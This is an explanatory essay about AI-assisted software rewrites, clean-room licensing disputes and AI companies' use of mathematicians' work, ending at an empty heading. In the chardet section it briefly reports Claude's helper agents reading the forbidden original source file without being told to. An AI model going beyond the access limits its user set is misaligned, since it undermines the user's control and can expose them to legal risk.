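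A person describes the interface, meaning the functions that other programs call, what they accept and what they return. She also collects test inputs with the correct outputs, often by running the old program. The agent writes a first version, then runs the tests, reads the error messages and changes the code until every test passes. Programs that used the old library can then use the new one without changes. If no protected part of the old code survives, the new author can publish the new library under the MIT licence, even though the old one was available only under a copyleft licence.

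To check this, authors and companies have relied on similarity scores. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested how much such a score can prove. They gave agents six copyleft Python projects and asked for rewrites that kept the behaviour. The agents could see the original code throughout, so none of the 69 rewrites was independent in any ordinary sense. The operator pasted in fixed prompts and never edited the code.

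For the first project, the initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes and the repairs another 15 minutes. All 15 rewrites passed the tests. The researchers then asked three agents to redesign each of the six projects from the ground up, with each agent doing so three times per project. Of these 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, and 34 of the 42 also passed the tests. Twenty-two scored no higher than 10.5%, the highest score between rewrites of entirely different projects.

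The scores also varied widely between identical runs. Claude rewrote one project three times from the same prompt and scored 48%, 2% and 39%. For every combination of agent and project, at least one of the three attempts scored below 25%. Someone who wants a low score can therefore try again and publish the lowest-scoring version, but a high score is still good evidence of copying.

The researchers also looked for other traces of the original, such as its outside libraries and its distinctive text and numbers. The rewrites kept about half of these. But new versions that one of the researchers wrote without copying contained about as many, because any face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same libraries. This comparison is fairly weak, since there was only one such version for each project and the researcher extended them after seeing early results. The tests were also limited,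 and ran between 20% and 58% of the lines in the original programs.

### The chardet dispute

A real case involving chardet prompted the experiment. Chardet is a Python library that guesses the character encoding of a text, and it has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim adapted it from Mozilla's code in 2006 under the Lesser GPL (LGPL), a milder copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, he writes that the licence had kept the library out of Python's standard library and that its design had become too slow.

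On 25 February 2026 he started a rewrite with Claude in an empty repository. He told Claude not to use code under the GPL or LGPL and not to look at the existing chardet, and he refused its first attempts to open his copy of the old code. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates the replacement, version 7.0.0, to 2 March. It describes the version as a ground-up rewrite under the MIT licence that kept the same name and interface and ran 41 times faster than its predecessor.

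Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to relicense the project. Three days after the release, Corbet (2026) reported in *The relicensing of chardet* Pilgrim's argument that they had known the original code too well for a rewrite to count as independent, and that using a code generator gave them no extra rights. Blanchard replied that the result mattered more than the process, and pointed to a JPlag comparison that found a maximum similarity of about 1.3% between the new version and the previous release.

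Blanchard first said that he had worked without access to the old source. The session transcripts he later published show several exceptions. He had directed Claude to a few old files that he had written almost entirely himself, for facts such as which encodings belong to which languages. On 27 February, Claude's helper agents also read all 567 lines of a central file without being told to. Claude used the file to make the new version accept the old one's settings. The main detection code was finished by then. Blanchard had written 510 of the file's lines and Pilgrim 32.

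The licence dispute has not gone to court. On 27 March Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, wrote that he saw no basis so far for requiring the new version to be under the LGPL, since nobody had identified any protected material that survived in it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bruce Perens also advised against rejecting such programs on legal grounds if checks show little similarity to other works. Blanchard has since moved the library from MIT to 0BSD, which imposes no conditions. This avoids the question of whether anyone can own code that an AI wrote.

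Many critics objected more to Blanchard keeping the name chardet than to his code. Few people would have minded if he had published the same program as a new library. Keeping the name gave him all of chardet's users at once. He defends this because they got a faster program without having to do anything. Redis also changed its license terms under a name that outsiders had helped to make valuable.

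### Why a trained model is a doubtful clean room

The traditional way to write an independent replacement is the clean room. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes the code. In Computer Associates v. Altai (1992), an American court held that a rewrite produced this way did not infringe. The separation is useful as evidence, because people who never saw a work cannot have copied it.

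A model trained on the original code is like a programmer who has read it. When Blanchard asked Claude to describe chardet from memory, it explained the design in detail, though it left out several components and made up names for things that have none in the code. Starting in an empty folder does not remove that knowledge. Ding and colleagues gave models only a written specification and an empty folder, with no internet access. These are about the strictest clean-room conditions anyone could set for an agent, yet 30 of Fable 5's 186 programs still shared more than half of their 12-token runs with the original.

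*Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) tries to restore the separation with two models. A strong model writes detailed instructions, and a weaker one, which could be trained only on permissively licensed code, follows them. But people often republish copyleft code under the wrong licence, so the weaker model's training data may include the original without anybody knowing.

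This weakens the claim of a clean room more than the claim of independence. American courts do not require a clean room. They ask whether the new program is substantially similar to the protected parts of the old one, after setting aside whatever the task dictates. Chardet's overlap is very low, and the matches that JPlag found were routine code. Corbet's counterexample is a translation into another programming language, which would also score very low but which most people would still call a derived work. Moumoula and colleagues conclude that a record of the process, including the prompts and the files the agent opened, is better evidence than any score. Even a complete record would not show what the model learned in training.

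### Closed programs are exposed too

Programmers can use the same methods on closed commercial software. Hobbyists have long reconstructed the source code of old video games from the finished programs so that they can repair the games, change them or run them on new machines. A moderately sized game took teams of volunteers years. On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, the website where many of them shared tools and tracked progress, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes its administrator as saying that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had greatly sped up the work but had broken the community. Some people had taken volunteers' unfinished reconstructions, completed them with AI and released them separately, with little effort to contribute to the original projects. Database companies accused cloud providers of similar conduct,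 but here the results were often public.

In the same month, the developer Brandon Thomas published replicas of Word, Excel and PowerPoint that he had written with Claude Opus 5.5, after doing the same for several Adobe programs. TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI* (2026) reports that they are free to download under MIT or Apache licences. Thomas estimates that the Excel replica has about 98% of the original's worksheet functions but is only half ready for real work, and that the Word replica has about 60% of Word's features overall. He calls the Word replica a clean-room reimplementation. That label is more convincing for Word than for an open library such as chardet, because Microsoft keeps its source code private and Claude is less likely to have learned from it.

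Small game developers also complain that people use AI to clone their games, so the victims are not only large companies. Someone rebuilding a game has the finished program on their own computer, and someone copying Word can see what every button does. But a customer of a hosted database can copy only its behaviour, as Amazon did with MongoDB, and not the private changes that make it fast or cheap to run. A closed model is even less exposed, because a competitor that distils its answers into a cheaper model still cannot recover its weights or training data.

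## Case histories from mathematics

### The mathlib licence

Most of the software owners objected to closed services only after a large company had started selling one. Mathlib's developers discussed closed use in August 2023, when language models were still poor at writing Lean proofs. HashiCorp changed Terraform's license the same month, and someone in the mathlib discussion linked to the protest against the change.

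Kurkiewicz (2023), in *License choice for mathlib 4*, asked whether mathlib's developers had chosen the permissive Apache 2.0 licence deliberately and were comfortable with the consequences. He had never contributed to the library and said he had no stake in the answer. He worried that a company such as Google or OpenAI would write a large collection of theorems on top of mathlib, use it to test its models, and keep it private as an advantage over competitors, which Apache 2.0 allows.

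Johan Commelin feared something more like the history of Macsyma, with a company building closed software on mathlib, selling it to universities and charging students to use it. Kurkiewicz doubted that universities were a big enough market for Google, but agreed that a smaller company might try. Another developer hoped that big companies would write large collections of theorems that used mathlib.

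Mario Carneiro, who had worked on formal libraries for years, replied that the choice of licence was deliberate and that mathlib was meant for closed uses too. Microsoft, and by then Amazon, had supported the project through Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, and Carneiro described permission for closed use as more or less a condition of that support. He would have gone further and put the library in the public domain, because "mathematics should be free in the most literal sense I can make it". He did not want a licence that required credit. He expected people to cite him, but thought academics should not need copyright courts to enforce citation. He found it terrifying that a mathematician might have to check a theorem's licence before using it.

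Eric Wieser thought mathlib's original developers had probably just copied Lean's own licence. He was less worried than Commelin because mathlib changes quickly and a product that shows it to users needs a recent version. If a company became a serious problem, the developers could relicense and "trap the company on an old version". Others pointed out that Lean's standard library was taking over definitions and lemmas from mathlib, and would have trouble staying permissively licensed if mathlib did not.

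Wieser's threat would work best against companies like the Terraform vendors, whose customers need the current version. It would be much less effective against a company that trains models, which could keep using the last Apache-licensed version and would mainly lose the newer parts of the library.

The discussion did not change mathlib's license, which is still Apache 2.0. It shows that some of the library's most active contributors foresaw closed use and accepted it, which can't be said of the people who started Elasticsearch. But only ten people took part, so it does not show that mathlib's hundreds of contributors consented to what followed.

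### How AlphaProof used mathlib

Kurkiewicz had imagined a company using a hidden collection as a test. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made one for training.

Formal proofs are good training material because Lean checks every step. To prove that n² + n is even for every natural number n, a model might start from the fact, already in mathlib, that every natural number is even or odd. Lean accepts this step and splits the goal into two cases, even n and odd n. If the model's next step does not follow, Lean returns an error. When no goals remain, the proof is complete, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the successful steps more likely. Nobody has to read the proof, so a company can repeat this millions of times. Proofs in ordinary English can't be checked this way, and a model trained on a fallible grader's marks can learn to write convincing mistakes.

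OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early Lean prover that learned from its own successful proofs. The prover solved a range of high-school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

DeepMind's AlphaProof used the same signal on a far larger scale. Its developers first trained a network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 proof steps from mathlib. This gave it a basic command of Lean, but there were too few problems in Lean for it to practise on. A second model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. AlphaProof could learn even from mistranslated problems, by proving or disproving them. For the hardest questions, it also practised for days on variations before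 answering.

On 25 July 2024, DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which had solved three of the six problems from that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours.

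DeepMind published the Olympiad proofs and an outline of the method, and promised more detail soon. The full account appeared in *Nature* on 12 November 2025, more than fifteen months later. Until then, outsiders could check AlphaProof's answers but could not tell how much of its ability came from mathlib, the translated problems or computing power. DeepMind appears to have kept the weights and the 80 million statements private, but in 2025 it published an openly licensed collection of unsolved conjectures written in Lean.

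Mathlib supplied a tiny part of AlphaProof's training data by volume, but its role was larger than that. The 80 million statements rely on mathlib's definitions, and AlphaProof's proofs use its theorems. Without mathlib, DeepMind would have had to build its own library, a task that took mathlib's contributors years. In the 2023 discussion, Yakov Pechersky made a similar point about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He thought DeepMind's advantage came more from carefully prepared data and money for training than from its code.

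Other companies now work on formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes the interest to a belief that general intelligence will need both the insights of machine learning and the precision of mathematics. According to the history published by Lean FRO, which develops Lean, Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026.

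### The unit distance result

OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture relied on published mathematics, not on a library like mathlib. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found that in a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed exponent above 1.

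In its announcement, OpenAI traced the idea to Erdős's grid, which corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The new construction starts from the same correspondence but draws on algebraic number theory, which studies larger number systems of this kind. OpenAI published the proof, comments from mathematicians it had invited to read it, and a chart of how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing, but did not release the model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later added that the result had come up while the company was evaluating an unreleased model.

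Mathematicians were impressed by the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes commentary that OpenAI requested from Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, who wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told The Washington Post (2026) that a general model had found the solution without human input or special training in mathematics. The newspaper disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

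Besides complaining about missing references, critics questioned how much the result revealed about the model. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* suggests that the problem might have been unusually easy for an AI, or that OpenAI might have found a better way to prompt its models. Either would make the proof weaker evidence of how fast models are improving, though no less correct. The blog also reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. This suggests that the private model was less essential than it had seemed, although anyone who tried after the announcement had the considerable advantage of knowing that the conjecture was false.

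OpenAI's success rates cover only the problem that its model had already solved. To judge the model's general ability, a mathematician would also need to know how many other problems it tried and failed to solve.

On 1 August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) lists a 249-page collection of manuscripts, explanations written by the model, and complete Lean proofs of all ten results under the Apache 2.0 licence, which mathlib also uses. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but argued that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how they were produced. Each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing at the prices of an existing model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the company did not say how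 many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who settled whether a flow that starts smoothly can blow up, meaning its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Proving any one of the four statements in the official problem is enough. According to statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. According to statements C and D, some flow breaks down, possibly with a smooth outside force acting on it.

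Most recent work on blow-ups relied on computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces a different approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation. He and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution on its own, into a flow that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But adding up the layers made the outside force on the fluid rough, and the Clay problem requires a smooth one.

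Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up this approach about a year before the dispute. Buckmaster describes their work as a personal collaboration in which they used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives the source for each date because the two sides disagree on some points.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
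| 2021 to 2023 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa develop their method and prove a blow-up with a rough force | Published work |
| 15 August 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blow-up of the Euler equations with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean, then start turning it into a readable paper | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
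| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach a proof for Navier–Stokes, about 88 hours after the first ones started | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean, and Bubeck and Buckmaster talk | Both sides |
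| 7 September, just before midnight | Buckmaster announces the pair's results and publishes a statement about OpenAI's conduct | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof and the Lean version | Public record |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the effort worked. The company gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem, so some groups tried to prove statements A and B and others C and D. About 100 agents spent roughly 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blow-up with no outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the groups' most useful ideas and pass them on. The group that proved statements C and D had about 10,000 agents working at once, and they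 exchanged 2.7 million messages.

OpenAI representatives estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

Both sides agree that a rumour set this off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was curious whether its own could too (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). OpenAI says it later realised that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved the Euler problem, not a Millennium problem. So it is documented that OpenAI started because it believed somebody else was ahead.

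Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute what the company knew about the pair's method. Buckmaster says that almost nobody else he knew of was working on a smooth force, and that hearing the word "forced" from OpenAI was a red flag. He alleges that the company turned to this route after hearing of the pair's progress. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the Euler proofs used totally different means, according to Bubeck, but that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's.

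OpenAI did not need a leak to find that method. Statements C and D mention the outside force, the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites the work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng that suggested a closely related strategy. The similarity is therefore weak evidence of a leak, but a tip about the method could still have influenced which groups received more agents. The records of OpenAI's decisions that week could settle this, but no outsider has examined them.

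Buckmaster also asked OpenAI whether the new model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex throughout the project. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. OpenAI later wrote that no one accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

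OpenAI could have trained on the drafts, since the pair had their Euler proof on 15 August and OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business customers, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Nobody has said publicly which kind of account the pair used. Even if OpenAI did train on the drafts, they might have had a negligible effect on the proof, because a model rarely memorises a text it has seen only a few times. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* suggests three facts that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what OpenAI's agent logs contain.

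The evidence is weakest on the argument over credit, most of which took place in private calls. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's removal from authorship because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from authorship of his own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he says he retracted at once.

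One message from Bubeck is public, and he confirms that he sent it. He told Alpöge that OpenAI's model had produced the proof "with very little human input" and offered the pair all the academic credit. Buckmaster says the claim about human input was untrue. OpenAI's description partly supports him, since people chose the problems, moved the agents and passed ideas between groups. But Bubeck says that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics.

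OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version, offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts, and said that it would not claim the prize, but it did not release the model. The European Mathematical Society welcomed the result but called the lack of general access to the model a major problem for open science. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that some experts may feel the result uses a loophole, because most of them write the equations without the outside force.

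Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that he was happy for Buckmaster, but that it would have been nice to finish the work himself.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks on a readable paper, but instead released the Euler proof in a form that Buckmaster described as "AI slop". Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, warned that even a rumour of progress can now set off an AI effort that overtakes a research project before it matures, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas with one another.

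### The October release

By 21 September the same internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, and OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it would consult an independent group about how to publish such results. The group, AGMAI, is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. It asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies.

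AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. AGMAI expected some companies to continue, so it also recommended how they should release their results. These recommendations start from the custom that a paper's authors understand the argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it, but an AI company can now publish a proof that nobody on its staff understands.

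A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice, but it clearly had not accepted the opening request. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) objected and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. By OpenAI's count, the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and had solved special cases of another 27%. It had attempted about 4,000 problems, of which it fully solved roughly one in seventeen. Solving that many is still extraordinary, and some of the results are among the most important in their fields. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Another proves that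 no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

OpenAI disclosed more about failures than it had in August by publishing how many problems the model had attempted. It also reported that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of its most powerful ChatGPT subscription. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Such prompts would be easy to publish, but OpenAI included them for only ten results. It also included summaries of the model's reasoning for those ten, which Leech and colleagues say it wrongly calls reasoning traces. For the other results, readers get the finished proof without the failed approaches, which can be useful to someone working on a related problem.

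The Lean files are the easiest part of the release for others to build on. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI promised to add more. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses mathlib's definition of the function, so readers can easily confirm that it matches the intended result. An outsider has repeated the check. By 10 October, however, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the results across the whole release.

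The papers without Lean proofs need more caution. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's warning that some of these results "could have issues". OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs within four days and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level. The proof about solutions in fractions depends on two other new results in the same release, so an error in either could affect it.

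Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She recognised a completely new construction in the proof, but compared the writing to that of someone on psychedelics and complained that it named earlier work without discussing it. Citing work without explaining it gives rather little credit, because it doesn't help readers trace the ideas.

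Mathematicians therefore took on much of the remaining work. Lance Fortnow sorted part of the release into a catalogue by topic and labelled each family of results that has a Lean proof. OpenAI promised to fund workshops on the major results and to improve the citations and explanations in later releases. It also said it was working towards releasing the model.

OpenAI gave its results away but kept the system that produced them, whereas Amazon sold access to an improved database and kept the improvements. A mathematician can use any of the 372 results in her next paper, but she cannot yet try the model that found them on her own problem or study how it works. OpenAI put the new Lean proofs in its own repository, so she cannot assume they are in mathlib, whose reviewers would have to examine any part that someone wanted to add.

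### Three kinds of taking

Across the four cases, AI companies use mathematicians' published results and problems, build on their library code, and sometimes act on knowledge of their unfinished research.

All the cases involve published work. The unit distance proof uses old number theory, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a strategy close to that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the October release answers questions that mathematicians had asked in public. No licence covers the ideas, so mathematicians can expect only credit in return, and OpenAI's record on credit is mixed. Its Navier–Stokes paper cites its predecessors, but experts found fault with the references in the unit distance and Unique Games papers. Unlike a published theorem, which stays useful however many people use it, a published problem is no longer available for others to solve once someone has solved it.

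Building on library code most closely resembles the software disputes. DeepMind took mathlib, ran it on its own machines, and kept most of what it built on top. Amazon did much the same with Elasticsearch, and both licences allowed this. OpenAI's Lean proofs also rely on mathlib, but the company published them, though the licence didn't require it. The comparison has limits, because mathlib's developers have no sales to lose, and some had said in advance they welcomed closed use. As in software, though, the library's maintainers depend on companies choosing to give something back.

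Acting on knowledge of unfinished work has no close parallel in the software cases. Elastic and Redis had already published the code that Amazon used, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge had not published their proof when OpenAI heard the rumour. OpenAI admits acting on the rumour but does not admit knowing anything about the method. A rumour alone can change what researchers do. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard that an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture might be coming.

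A licence is little help here, because a research plan discussed at a conference is not a copyrighted text, and nobody owns a rumour that someone is close to a proof. But OpenAI was acting as a service provider when it held the drafts that Buckmaster put into Codex, so for those drafts its terms on customers' data matter more than any open-source licence. The nearest software equivalent would be a cloud provider that read a customer's private code and then built a competing product, which none of the database companies accused Amazon of doing.

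## Declarations, pledges and votes on what is owed

Licences don't cover theorems, open problems or research plans, so mathematicians have mostly answered AI companies with public statements. In these, mathematicians set out what companies owe the people whose work they use, or make promises about their own conduct.

### The Leiden Declaration

The most detailed statement is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group of sixteen published on 2 June. It grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University on the mechanisation of mathematics, whose roughly 60 attendees included historians, philosophers and people with industry experience. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, convened the group, which spent eight months on the text and collected comments on a draft. Portegies told Scientific American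 that AI proofs often lead people to "retreat behind closed doors" because of the commercial interest.

The group charges that models trained on published papers often return results without properly citing the work they combine. It also charges that companies obtained much of their data by exploiting licences and access arrangements "not made with artificial intelligence in mind", or by violating copyright. The charge about licences fits some works better than others. A mathematician who put a paper under CC BY in 2012 could hardly have foreseen language models, but mathlib's developers discussed closed use by Google and OpenAI in 2023 and kept the Apache licence. A company that trains on papers under arXiv's own licence is relying on an exception to copyright rather than on the licence.

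The declaration calls for mathematical societies to draft sample licensing agreements, on the principle that nobody should use material as training data without consent. It also calls for publishing agreements that let authors opt out. Only the consent rule would protect an author who never read the training clause in her contract. Neither rule binds a company that the law allows to train without permission.

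The group places most of the duty of attribution on mathematicians. It says that anyone who uses AI in research should make an effort to find and credit the sources that made the result possible, and should state in the paper where they could not. It also says that governments should strengthen authors' legal protections, and that companies that collaborate with mathematicians should meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues. The group doesn't ask companies for money or model weights, but it lists among the values of mathematics that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument.

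The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. Its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote about human judgement and fair and transparent practices but did not mention training data. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, called the declaration a "timely wake-up call" and a starting point for discussion. Jeremy Avigad's institute at Carnegie Mellon described the recommendations as intentionally modest. Michael Harris, who belonged to the working group, wrote in *mathematics is not rational really*, in his newsletter siliconreckoner, that the declaration had come to represent "something of a consensus" by the summer's International Congress of Mathematicians.

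Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reported more than 2,100 signatures on the Leiden Declaration in June. The declaration's website listed 4,445 on 24 November, and its *Signatories* page has listed 4,487.

### Protests in September

Three more statements appeared within three days in September, shortly after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had planned a "Mathathon" for 30 October, in which participants would work on open problems by prompting AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in credits for their models. An *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, whose first signatory was the Caltech doctoral student Tasmin Chu, called on the organisers to suspend it.

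The letter's complaint concerns labour more than training data. When a company announces an AI-generated result, mathematicians have to check it, explain it and sometimes show that it is wrong, and nobody pays or credits them. The signatories argued that the Mathathon would create more of this work, because undergraduates may lack the expertise to verify their results. Open-source maintainers have a similar grievance when a company ships their program to its customers and leaves the maintainers to deal with the bug reports.

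On 10 September, Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, announced that the company would withdraw its sponsorship of the Caltech "Mathathon" (McKay, 2026, *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech ‘Mathathon’*).

The next day 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published a declaration. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, so companies that use famous problems as a benchmark work against the purpose of mathematics. They also objected that companies rush to announce solutions without taking time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They did not mention licences or consent to training. The text came from about a week of discussion among the medallists, and Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted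 that they had no time to consult more widely. The declaration had more than 7,200 signatories by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

One of those responses came from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who thought it naive to be surprised that corporations have their own goals. He also said that universities and journals have for decades rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing them. The other came from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and that machine-made proofs continue this practice.

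The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he explained that many mathematicians, including himself, care mainly about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that. He did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him free early access to some of its models but had never paid him.

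The Association for Human Mathematics, which announced itself on 12 September, asks its members for promises. Work on it had started before the Navier–Stokes news, as Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports. Membership is free, public and open to anyone in mathematical research from graduate students upwards. The Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* page sets out two required commitments:

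- Members do not work with commercial AI companies, whether by providing technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity.
- Members do not publish mathematical texts generated by AI models, including papers, referee reports and lecture notes.

Members may also join an "AI-free caucus" and promise not to use AI models in their research. An early count gave 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) reports 1,008 members on 21 October, 654 of them (about 65%) in the caucus.

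A member who keeps all three promises and posts her papers on arXiv still supplies training data to the companies she refuses to work for, because none of the promises stops a company from using what members publish.

### A vote among programmers

Programmers have held at least one vote on similar questions. Codeberg, a non-profit association in Germany, hosts open-source projects, and its active members decide its policy. In July 2026 they passed two motions about language models, which *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) describes.

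In one motion, Codeberg promised not to train generative models on its users' code or data, and declared such models incompatible with responsibly maintaining free software. The promise binds Codeberg but not the companies that collect code from its site. The other, more controversial motion bans "vibe-coded" projects, those produced mainly by prompting a model. It passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions. The tally therefore measures opposition to hosting AI-written code, not opinion on what AI companies owe for training.

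Codeberg's staff also complain about how companies collect the code. Anyone can copy a whole project with one command, which puts little load on the site. But AI companies' crawlers open every page, including every old version of every file, and each request makes Codeberg's database do a lot of work. The staff think users of shared work should at least collect it without overloading the site that shares it.

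### What the counts can show

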